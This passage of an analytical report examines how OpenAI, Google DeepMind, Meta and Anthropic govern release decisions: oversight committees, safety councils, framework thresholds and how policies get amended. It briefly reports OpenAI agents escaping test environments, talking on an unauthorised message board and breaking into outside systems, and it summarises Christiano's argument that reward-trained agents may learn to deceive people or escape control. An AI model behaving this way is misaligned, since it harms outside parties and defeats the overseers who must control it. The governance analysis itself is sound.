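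The suit also suggests that California did not learn everything it wanted to know from the regular meetings. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The lawsuit came four months after the attack. If OpenAI bypassed the committee, Bonta could ask for an emergency order much sooner, but customers might already be using the model.

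### Kolter's seat as an observer

Kolter is the only founding member of the 2024 oversight committee who was kept off OpenAI Group's board in the restructuring. He can attend all meetings of that board and its committees but can't vote. He receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

This gives him two advantages. He has no seat on the company's board, so he doesn't owe its stockholders a director's duties. He can also compare what managers tell the SSC about a launch with what they tell the company's directors, and would be well placed to notice if they described a test result as worrying in one meeting and routine in the other.

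But as an observer, Kolter has a right only to information shared with the company's directors, which does not help him if managers fail to tell them about a problem. He can ask questions, and a refusal to answer the chair of the SSC would itself be a warning sign, but he has to know what to ask about.

The other three members from 2024 sit on both boards. The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap by requiring that, within a year, another director serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano meets Delaware's version, which requires two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's version refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

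### Five part-time members

The SSC has good technical expertise by the standards of a board committee. Kolter is a machine learning researcher, Christiano has spent most of his career on AI safety, and Nakasone knows a great deal about cyberattacks. Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and D'Angelo bring legal and business experience. The committee should be able to understand a well-written safety report and notice when an argument doesn't follow from the evidence.

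The committee's five members have expertise but limited time. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs Quora, and Christiano also works for the US government. If each member gave the committee one day a week, it would have 65 working days a quarter. At half a day each, the 130 quarterly training decisions in the earlier example would take all of that time and leave none for launches. The committee therefore has to concentrate on a few important decisions and rely on other people to identify them.

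Having its own staff would help the committee a lot. Two or three full-time researchers could read the raw test results, interview the people who ran the tests and warn members about problems before a meeting. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it announced were mostly for grantmaking and general operations.

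Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI must give the Foundation free access to employees, research and models when the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for engineers to rerun a suspicious test. But borrowed employees would return to the company afterwards and might hesitate to embarrass their managers, so they would not fully replace staff the committee hires itself.

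The committee relies on the people it oversees for most of its information. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, but the board no longer receives each SAG case automatically. The committee has formal authority to halt a release, but managers hold much of the real authority because they choose what to tell it.

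The Foundation also stands to lose a lot of money if OpenAI's value falls. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the Foundation would hold a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth $130 billion, and that OpenAI did not respond to a request for details about protecting the Foundation's independence. By September 2026 the stake was worth nearly $200 billion. If halting a major release cut OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could otherwise have given away.

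Directors are not supposed to weigh stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but the Foundation is a stockholder whose money is meant to serve the mission. A director could argue in good faith that losing $10 billion meant for medical research would also harm the mission. The rule would be stronger if it explicitly barred directors from considering the Foundation's wealth in safety decisions.

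### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and become a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on methods to make AI systems do what people intend. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He is probably the committee's most experienced specialist in the risk that people lose control of AI.

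*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. A constant 4 per cent a year would give about 11.5 per cent over three years, so Christiano expects the danger to grow. He describes the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

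His argument has two parts. First, AI may soon be able to do all AI research. Better AI would then produce better AI researchers, and this cycle might overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He thinks algorithms could improve more within six months than they have in the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He is very unsure when full automation will arrive and gives a range from several months to several years.

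Second, companies train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. An agent might learn that it gets more reward by deceiving people, gathering resources or escaping their control. Christiano thinks recent incidents suggest that this possibility is more than theoretical. Rapid progress would make the problem harder to solve and the consequences of failure much worse.

He does not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he called the SSC's role important and challenging. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also said that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. The other committee members' attitude encouraged him.

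It is a good sign that the Foundation appointed someone willing to say this publicly. Raj pointed out in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that the appointment came amid renewed scrutiny of OpenAI after its agents had broken into outside computer systems. A sceptic might therefore see it partly as an attempt to restore trust, but it can be that and still be a good sign. Christiano has only one vote on the committee, but as a specialist he could have much more influence than that if the other members rely on his judgement.

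The committee's powers imperfectly match Christiano's concerns. An AI system that automates research would do most of its work inside OpenAI, possibly long before a public release. If the committee's approval right doesn't cover internal use, Christiano could vote against releasing such a model to customers, and OpenAI could still use it to develop the next one.

He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests frontier models, including for national security risks. The OpenAI Foundation said in a note to its announcement that he would "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". This appears to apply only to his government work, so he could vote on OpenAI's releases but could not help the government test models from OpenAI or its competitors.

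This fairly strict rule addresses the most obvious conflict, that he might treat OpenAI too leniently or its rivals too harshly, but it also means the government loses some of his expertise. The announcement has no rule for confidential information about rival companies that he may already have learned in his government work, although his legal duties as an adviser presumably still apply.

### How often the committee has intervened

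In 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential, but he said it could "request delays of model releases" until OpenAI had taken certain precautions. "Request" is weaker than the wording of the agreements with the two states, though Kolter may have been speaking informally.

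Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that, according to his testimony, the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. In many other cases, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

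The informal delays may be the more important part of this testimony because they suggest that OpenAI normally waits for the committee to finish its review before launching a major model. If so, the committee can hold a model back by asking for better evidence. In practice, this looks more like a right of approval than a veto that the committee must actively use.

The testimony also partly answers one of the committee's critics. In October 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Two formal delays are some evidence that it has, but Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and they may have been short. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee, or that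 it has asked only for delays they were already willing to accept.

Even less is known about what the SSC did in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. In May, two months before the attack, OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating on an unauthorised message board but did not understand its significance. If they did not pass this on, the committee had little chance to intervene.

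OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont does not mention the SSC. The committee may have asked for the delay privately, or managers may have acted before it needed to.

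Kolter has a reasonable case for keeping the committee's discussions confidential, because managers may be more open about a model's weaknesses if they don't expect to read about them in the press. But OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed each year, how many it delayed and for how long. The memorandum already requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include the committee's interventions in that report.

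## Safety councils inside Google and Meta

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. The lab has safety councils, but it has no independent board and no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or Responsible Scaling Officer. Its head reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, who is also in charge of the products that use the lab's models. Because Google owns DeepMind outright, it can reorganize the lab's safety staff with an internal memo, whereas Microsoft, an outside investor in OpenAI, needed OpenAI's agreement to set up their joint Deployment Safety Board.

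Being part of a large company has some advantages for safety. Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to delay a model more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, which depend on selling access to theirs. It also had lawyers, security specialists and compliance staff long before it had a frontier model. But more people inside the company are waiting for each model. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of memos from August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Gemini powers features of Google Search and an app with more than 950 million monthly users. Holding back a Gemini model may also delay launches elsewhere in Google.

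### The councils and their members

Google DeepMind's main internal review group is the Responsibility and Safety Council. It evaluates the lab's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on how it develops AI. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chaired it before the lab's reorganisation in August 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

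The AGI Safety Council studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. DeepMind co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg leads the council. It recommends safety measures and works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained in a post on its approach to AGI.

Google has other bodies with a say over models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum inside DeepMind and an AGI Futures Council above it:

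| Body | Known leaders or members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Ibrahim and King, co-chairs until at least mid-2026 | Reviews projects against the AI Principles; advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Legg, chair | Analyses AGI risks; recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not public | "approves model releases" |
| Google Trust & Compliance Council | Not public | One of the bodies that could approve a response to a dangerous model under the framework of February 2025 |
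| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations to Alphabet's board and management |

The two DeepMind councils have knowledgeable leaders. Legg was writing about the dangers of AGI before he helped found the company in 2010, and Ibrahim is senior enough to get other managers' attention. But the Responsibility and Safety Council's job is "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, and it will probably find it harder to refuse those teams as a partner than it would as an inspector. In addition, Ibrahim's main job was to keep the lab running well, which normally includes releasing models on time.

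### When a model reaches an alert threshold

Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Below each of these is an alert threshold, an early warning that a model may soon reach the critical level. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the procedure is as follows:

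1. Staff test a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first release outside Google. They test later versions again if the model has become substantially more capable.
2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with help from inside and outside experts if necessary.
3. They draw up a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply move the alert threshold.
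4. If the model has reached the critical level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.
5. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model to outsiders only if it is.

Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks. A model that reaches one needs the governance function's approval but not a safety case.

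Google DeepMind does not specify who approves the response plan or what the "appropriate governance function" is. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) listed councils that could approve the plan, but *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, omitted the list.

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
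|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the response plan | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who approves release at a critical level | "appropriate corporate governance body" | "appropriate governance function" | "appropriate governance function" |
| Internal use that needs approval | None specified | Large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research dangerously | High-risk use of such models, or of models that might evade human control |
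| Could the plan put development on hold? | Yes, explicitly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Even version 2.0 did not guarantee any single council a say over a response plan, because Google could choose which council to ask for approval. The framework listed the councils with "and/or", so if the AGI Safety Council had rejected a plan, Google could have asked the Trust & Compliance Council to approve it and still followed the framework. The words "such as" also allowed Google to use a body that was not on the list.

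The newer versions cover internal use better. Under version 3.1, for example, staff need approval before using a model to automate AI research or build Google's security systems if the model has reached the relevant level. But Google DeepMind requires these safeguards for deployment, not for further training, so the governance function does not have to approve a decision to keep improving a dangerous model. The lab must still judge the security around the model's weights adequate before it continues training.

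Gemini 3 Pro shows how a model can reach an alert threshold without going to the governance function. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The lab concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Under version 3.0 of the framework, which applied at the time, its cyber risk was therefore acceptable for release without a safety case, though the lab kept safeguards in place as a precaution. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary.

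So the finding that a model is below the critical level matters more than anything the governance function does afterwards. Deciding what 11 out of 12 and 0 out of 13 mean together takes judgement. OpenAI at least names the Safety Advisory Group as the body that makes such findings, while Google DeepMind wrote only that "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment".

An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, came closer to the limit. In 2025 the lab could not initially rule out that it had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but after further analysis decided that it had not. Version 2.0 was in force when Google launched Deep Think that August, so one of the councils should probably have approved the response plan. In its summary of the episode, the lab does not say which council, if any, did so.

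Google's governance function may also consider, when it judges the remaining risk, that competitors' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before it can rely heavily on that argument, but Google can consider it in an ordinary review.

### Can any of these bodies stop a launch?

On paper, Google has two approval requirements that could stop a model's release. Every release needs approval from the Launch Review forum, and if a model has reached a dangerous level, its release also depends on the governance function accepting the remaining risk. The forum and the governance function may be the same body under different names. Either approval power is stronger than the advisory role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

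But Google has not explained who sits on the forum, whether it votes or who can overrule it. If most members manage products, a safety specialist could lose every close decision. Version 3.1's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". Escalation usually means taking a dispute to a more senior manager, so a serious disagreement between safety reviewers and product leaders would probably end with Pichai. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement overall but describes the new governance section as "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

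Alphabet's directors could overrule Pichai, and some of them sit on the AGI Futures Council, where they should hear about the main dangers. But the council advises on long-term questions, and Google does not say it has any role in approving models. Alphabet also has not announced a board committee that can halt releases, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can.

Google has published nothing that shows any council can block a launch that Pichai wants. The councils may have privately blocked launches he wanted, or persuaded him to wait, but outsiders have no record of their decisions. Sometimes outsiders have not even had the test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, and still had not published one when Fortune (2025) wrote about the omission on 9 April.

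### DeepMind's attempts to gain independence

DeepMind's founders wanted much stronger protection than this. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders secured a promise of an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google never disclosed the board's members. In 2019, *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported that an agreement between the two companies would put the board in control of any AGI that DeepMind created. If so, the board would have had more formal authority than any of today's councils, but outsiders never saw the board use it.

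DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought a single corporation should not control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

A separate structure might have given DeepMind's leaders the right to refuse Google a model, though they would still have depended on Google for money and computing power. Google also reasonably objected to paying for research that somebody else controlled. But DeepMind ended up with councils that Google can reorganise whenever it likes, whereas OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes its committee's authority.

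On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

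The dispute was about who belonged on the council, not about a risky product, so it is weak evidence of how Google would treat unwelcome safety advice. But it does show how little protection an advisory body has if the company can abolish it quickly. A council with fixed terms and a published charter might have survived the dispute, perhaps with different members.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

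DeepMind became more closely tied to Google's products over the following years. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as head of the lab to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab and reports to Pichai, while Hassabis still advises its leaders.

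Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. He was already Google's chief AI architect, a post Pichai created in June 2025 to lead AI-powered product development (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). If DeepMind's councils still answer to the head of the lab, they answer to someone responsible for both building the models and selling them. Hassabis also had commercial duties, but he had spent years arguing for DeepMind's independence and, as a founder, had the standing to resist Pichai.

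Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change shifted power from DeepMind back to Mountain View, Google's headquarters in California. Google was also under commercial pressure at the time. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and several leading researchers had left for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Pichai told staff that "we have to continue to move fast". All this makes the safety reviewers' job harder, though it doesn't mean that the lab will release unsafe models.

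Google moved about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some employees feared the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks in new models.

After the move, the reviewers no longer work under Kavukcuoglu, so they can criticise his models without worrying about what he will think of them. But they now work in global affairs, which defends Google in front of governments and may not want its staff to write down that a model is dangerous. The reviewers may also see less of the day-to-day research, which would give them less evidence to base an objection on. It is unclear whether the Responsibility and Safety Council moved with the team, or who chairs it now.

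### Meta's leadership team and the Muse delay

Meta has disclosed less of a governance structure than Google. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 describes how teams would test a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. Research or product teams review that assessment, with specialists from other departments as needed. A "leadership team" then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires better safeguards.

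Under the framework, Meta promises to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable somebody to carry out one of the catastrophes the company considers. If a model would help significantly without making such a catastrophe possible, Meta can keep working on it but promises not to release it until safeguards have lowered the risk. These rules matter especially at Meta because it has published the weights of many of its models.

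At Meta, the leadership team decides which of the framework's categories a model belongs to. Meta did not name the team's members in the framework, appoint an officer comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or give a board committee the right to stop a release. The board's audit and risk oversight committee has no part in the framework's decisions. Meta has reorganised its AI work since publishing the framework and may have changed the team's members.

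Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a model in Muse, its current model family, over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the AI industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so the delay supported his argument that companies can be trusted to act on their own.

The delay is evidence that safety concerns can hold up a launch at Meta, but much weaker evidence of who made the decision. Zuckerberg might have ordered the delay himself, accepted a recommendation from the leadership team, or learned of it from engineers who had already missed the date. He most likely at least approved it, because a chief executive would rarely leave the launch date of a flagship model to others.

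Nobody at Meta can force Mark Zuckerberg to delay a model's release. He holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Because he needs nobody's agreement, he could also stop a model faster than the leaders of the other companies compared in this report. If he were determined to release one, he would face only persuasion, resignations and the law.

### Councils without a named officer

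The best argument for councils is that no single person understands all the dangers of a frontier model. Assessing them may take a virologist, a security engineer, a lawyer and someone who knows how customers behave. A council can bring these people together, and its work continues if one of them leaves. It is also harder for a chief executive to intimidate or replace eight people than one.

Critics can reply that sharing a decision among several groups leaves none of them feeling responsible for it. Suppose three councils review a dangerous model, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of noticing the danger. At least one will notice 97.3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³). But if each council relaxes because it expects the other two to be careful, and its chance falls to 30 per cent, that figure drops to 65.7 per cent (1 − 0.7³). Google would then do slightly better with one diligent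 officer who had a 70 per cent chance of noticing.

A named officer is also easier to question. If Anthropic releases a dangerous model, journalists, courts and employees know that two people had to approve it, whereas with Google they would first have to find out which body acted as the "appropriate governance function" and who was on it. A company can have both a named officer and councils, as many banks do.

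At Meta, the lack of a named officer matters less than it seems to, because everybody knows that Zuckerberg makes the final decision. But nobody inside the company can hold him to account. Google is harder to judge. It says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and its staff may know exactly who can refuse a launch, in which case the councils could be working well. But Google has published too little for outsiders to distinguish this from a system in which one body advises, another approves and Pichai decides. It could settle most of the doubt, without disclosing anything about how its models work, by naming the body that approves releases, listing its members and publishing the rule for resolving disagreements with product leaders.

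## Who can change the rules these posts enforce

Most of these posts and committees get their powers from a company policy, so whoever can amend the policy can change the threshold an officer applies, the evidence the officer sees or the officer's job. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework that no longer named its safety councils. Nobody had to overrule the councils to do this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a partial exception, because its power to halt a release is also part of an agreement with California.

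Suppose a framework requires an officer's approval for any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A new model scores 60 and the officer refuses. If the board then raises the threshold to 70, the company no longer needs the officer's approval for this model or for a later one that scores 65. Overriding the officer would settle only this case, but amending the framework also settles every later case like it. The company can also present the amendment as an improvement to the policy, and it may well be one.

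Amending a policy is usually slower than overriding an officer, and it tends to leave a public record. Frameworks also have to change as models become more capable. When Anthropic wrote the first one in 2023, language models were little more than chat programs. They now write and run code and carry out long tasks on their own, so an officer bound by the 2023 rules would be testing for some of the wrong things. The important details are who must agree to a change and whether it can apply to a model already waiting for approval.

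### How the three companies amend their frameworks

| Framework | Who proposes changes | Who approves them | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and RSO | Board of directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not specified | Leadership | The SAG, which makes a recommendation; the board, which can reverse the decision |
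| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not public | Not public | Not public |

If Anthropic's chief executive and RSO must propose policy changes together, the RSO can protect a rule by refusing to propose its removal. The board could probably still amend the policy without either of them. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed, but outsiders are not guaranteed any time to object beforehand.

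The SAG is in a weaker position because leadership can reject its advice both on a model and on the rules for assessing models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework and had it recommend changes in its regular reports. This gave the people who ran the tests a documented way to report that a rule no longer worked, but version 2 has no named role for them.

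### Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's board once had to approve the company's dangerous-capability tests in advance. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped that requirement in October 2024 because the best tests changed too often for the board to keep up. It instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. The change was probably worthwhile, since directors are badly placed to judge individual tests, but it shows that a change of method can also remove someone's right to decide.

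Version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models that needed the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. Less than two months later, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Under the old promise, it would probably have needed to define a full set of ASL-4 tests by then.

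Version 2.2 is harder to defend. On 14 May 2025, eight days before that launch, it dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote, but an edit's importance is better judged by whether a model or safeguard could fail under the old wording and pass under the new one than by its length. Here, a security system that stopped outside hackers but not a skilled employee could do that.

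Amodei and Kaplan had to propose the change, so Kaplan, as RSO, appears to have supported it. The board could have rejected it. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether its security would have met the earlier standard, so it is unclear whether the launch depended on the amendment. The company could have avoided suspicion that it did by applying the looser standard only to models it had not yet finished training.

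### What replaced the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the commitment to pause in February 2026 with promises that depend on competitors. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, those past the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
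- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. This could easily happen, because if Anthropic had four close competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of making a strong safety argument, all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The first promise can also expire during the delay. If Anthropic has a six-month lead and needs nine months to make a model safe, its competitors may catch up before it finishes, and it would then be free to continue.

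Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The activation is consistent with what it told investors about automated AI research, but does not by itself require the company to delay anything. Anthropic would first need evidence about its competitors, and it concedes in the policy that it will often not have enough.

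Version 3.0 also moved many of Anthropic's safety plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company calls ambitious but not binding. The board and the trust receive the Roadmap, but the policy does not require the board to approve changes to it. So management can apparently revise a safety goal without using the amendment procedure. At least some of the changes so far have been encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company removed a goal for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters because it had met the goal almost three months early.

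### Kaplan's reasons and the critics' reply

Kaplan told TIME in February 2026 that it did not make sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping its own training would not help anyone. Anthropic argued this at greater length in its announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and gave three reasons.

First, the thresholds had turned out much vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

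Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

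Critics reply that a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed version 3.0 among actions he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated concern about safety, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered with his own list of costly decisions, including strict biological filters and a delay to Claude Mythos. These are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. But the company chose each of them at the time, whereas the old commitment was supposed to hold even if its leaders later changed their minds.

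Chris Painter of METR told TIME about a different worry. He thought that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually and never reach a point that made anyone stop. A lab could honestly conclude in each Risk Report that its latest model was only slightly riskier than the last.

The older policy had an exception for careless competitors, which left Williams and Freund less alarmed than some other critics. That exception makes the loss smaller, but it also weakens Anthropic's case for the change. If a careless competitor was about to overtake it, Anthropic could already have used the exception. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it still promises to delay under version 3.0. The main difference is therefore that version 3.0 lets Anthropic continue when it is unsure what its competitors are doing, whereas version 2 required it to stop.

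The amendment clause made Amodei and the RSO, Kaplan, responsible for proposing version 3.0, and Kaplan publicly defended it. The board could have rejected it, while the trust could only give its opinion. Kaplan therefore helped loosen the rules he had to enforce, perhaps because he thought they no longer worked.

The change also made later decisions easier. It came only two weeks after the difficult judgement about Claude Opus 4.6, and under version 2, crossing the AI research threshold would have brought further requirements. The company said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company paused while careless ones continued, had "not yet arisen".

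### Five versions in 134 days

Anthropic published four more versions by 8 July 2026, an average of one every five weeks:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Drops the commitment to pause; adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap | Large, mostly looser |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may always choose to pause | Mostly small |
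| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the trust request external reviews and approve reviewers; guarantees it regular briefings | Moderate, stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Large, mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the AI research threshold; limits who sees unredacted Risk Reports; requires disclosure of redactions | Moderate, mixed |

Companies can also strengthen their rules. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to consult the trust about external reviewers, and version 3.2, nine weeks later, required it to get the trust's approval.

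The change to the biological weapons threshold in version 3.3 is harder to classify. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team develop a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the model has to replace expertise that only a small number of world-leading specialists have, but the weapon only has to be about as damaging as COVID-19. A model that helped a team a great deal without replacing such a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

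Anthropic also changed the rate of progress used as the baseline for its AI research threshold. Version 3.0 required a model to be able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.4 required progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. If that fastest rate was one and a half times the 2018–2024 average, the threshold would rise from two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate to three. Anthropic still determined in November that it had met the threshold, which is some evidence that it did not design the changes to avoid ever meeting it.

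Smaller edits also loosened the rules for Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only has to seek comprehensive internal feedback, and the reviewers no longer have to be separate from the drafters. The rule for including unreleased models also became narrower. In version 3.0, a model that Anthropic used only internally could qualify because of its biological risks. Under version 3.4, only risks from misalignment or automated research count, so an internal model could be unusually good at designing viruses and still not have to appear in a Risk Report.

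Five versions in 134 days is a lot to follow for directors and trustees who have other jobs, and they may have relied heavily on management's account of which changes mattered. The frequent changes also complicate the annual outside review of Anthropic's procedures, since the reviewer may have to check different decisions against different versions.

### OpenAI's rule about competitors

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. In the beta version, staff scored the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with strong safeguards could already count as "medium risk". In version 2, they rate the model's capabilities and assess the safeguards separately. The change was therefore less dramatic than it sounds in Fortune (2025), which reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models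 with suitable safeguards, after previously ruling out anything above "medium risk".

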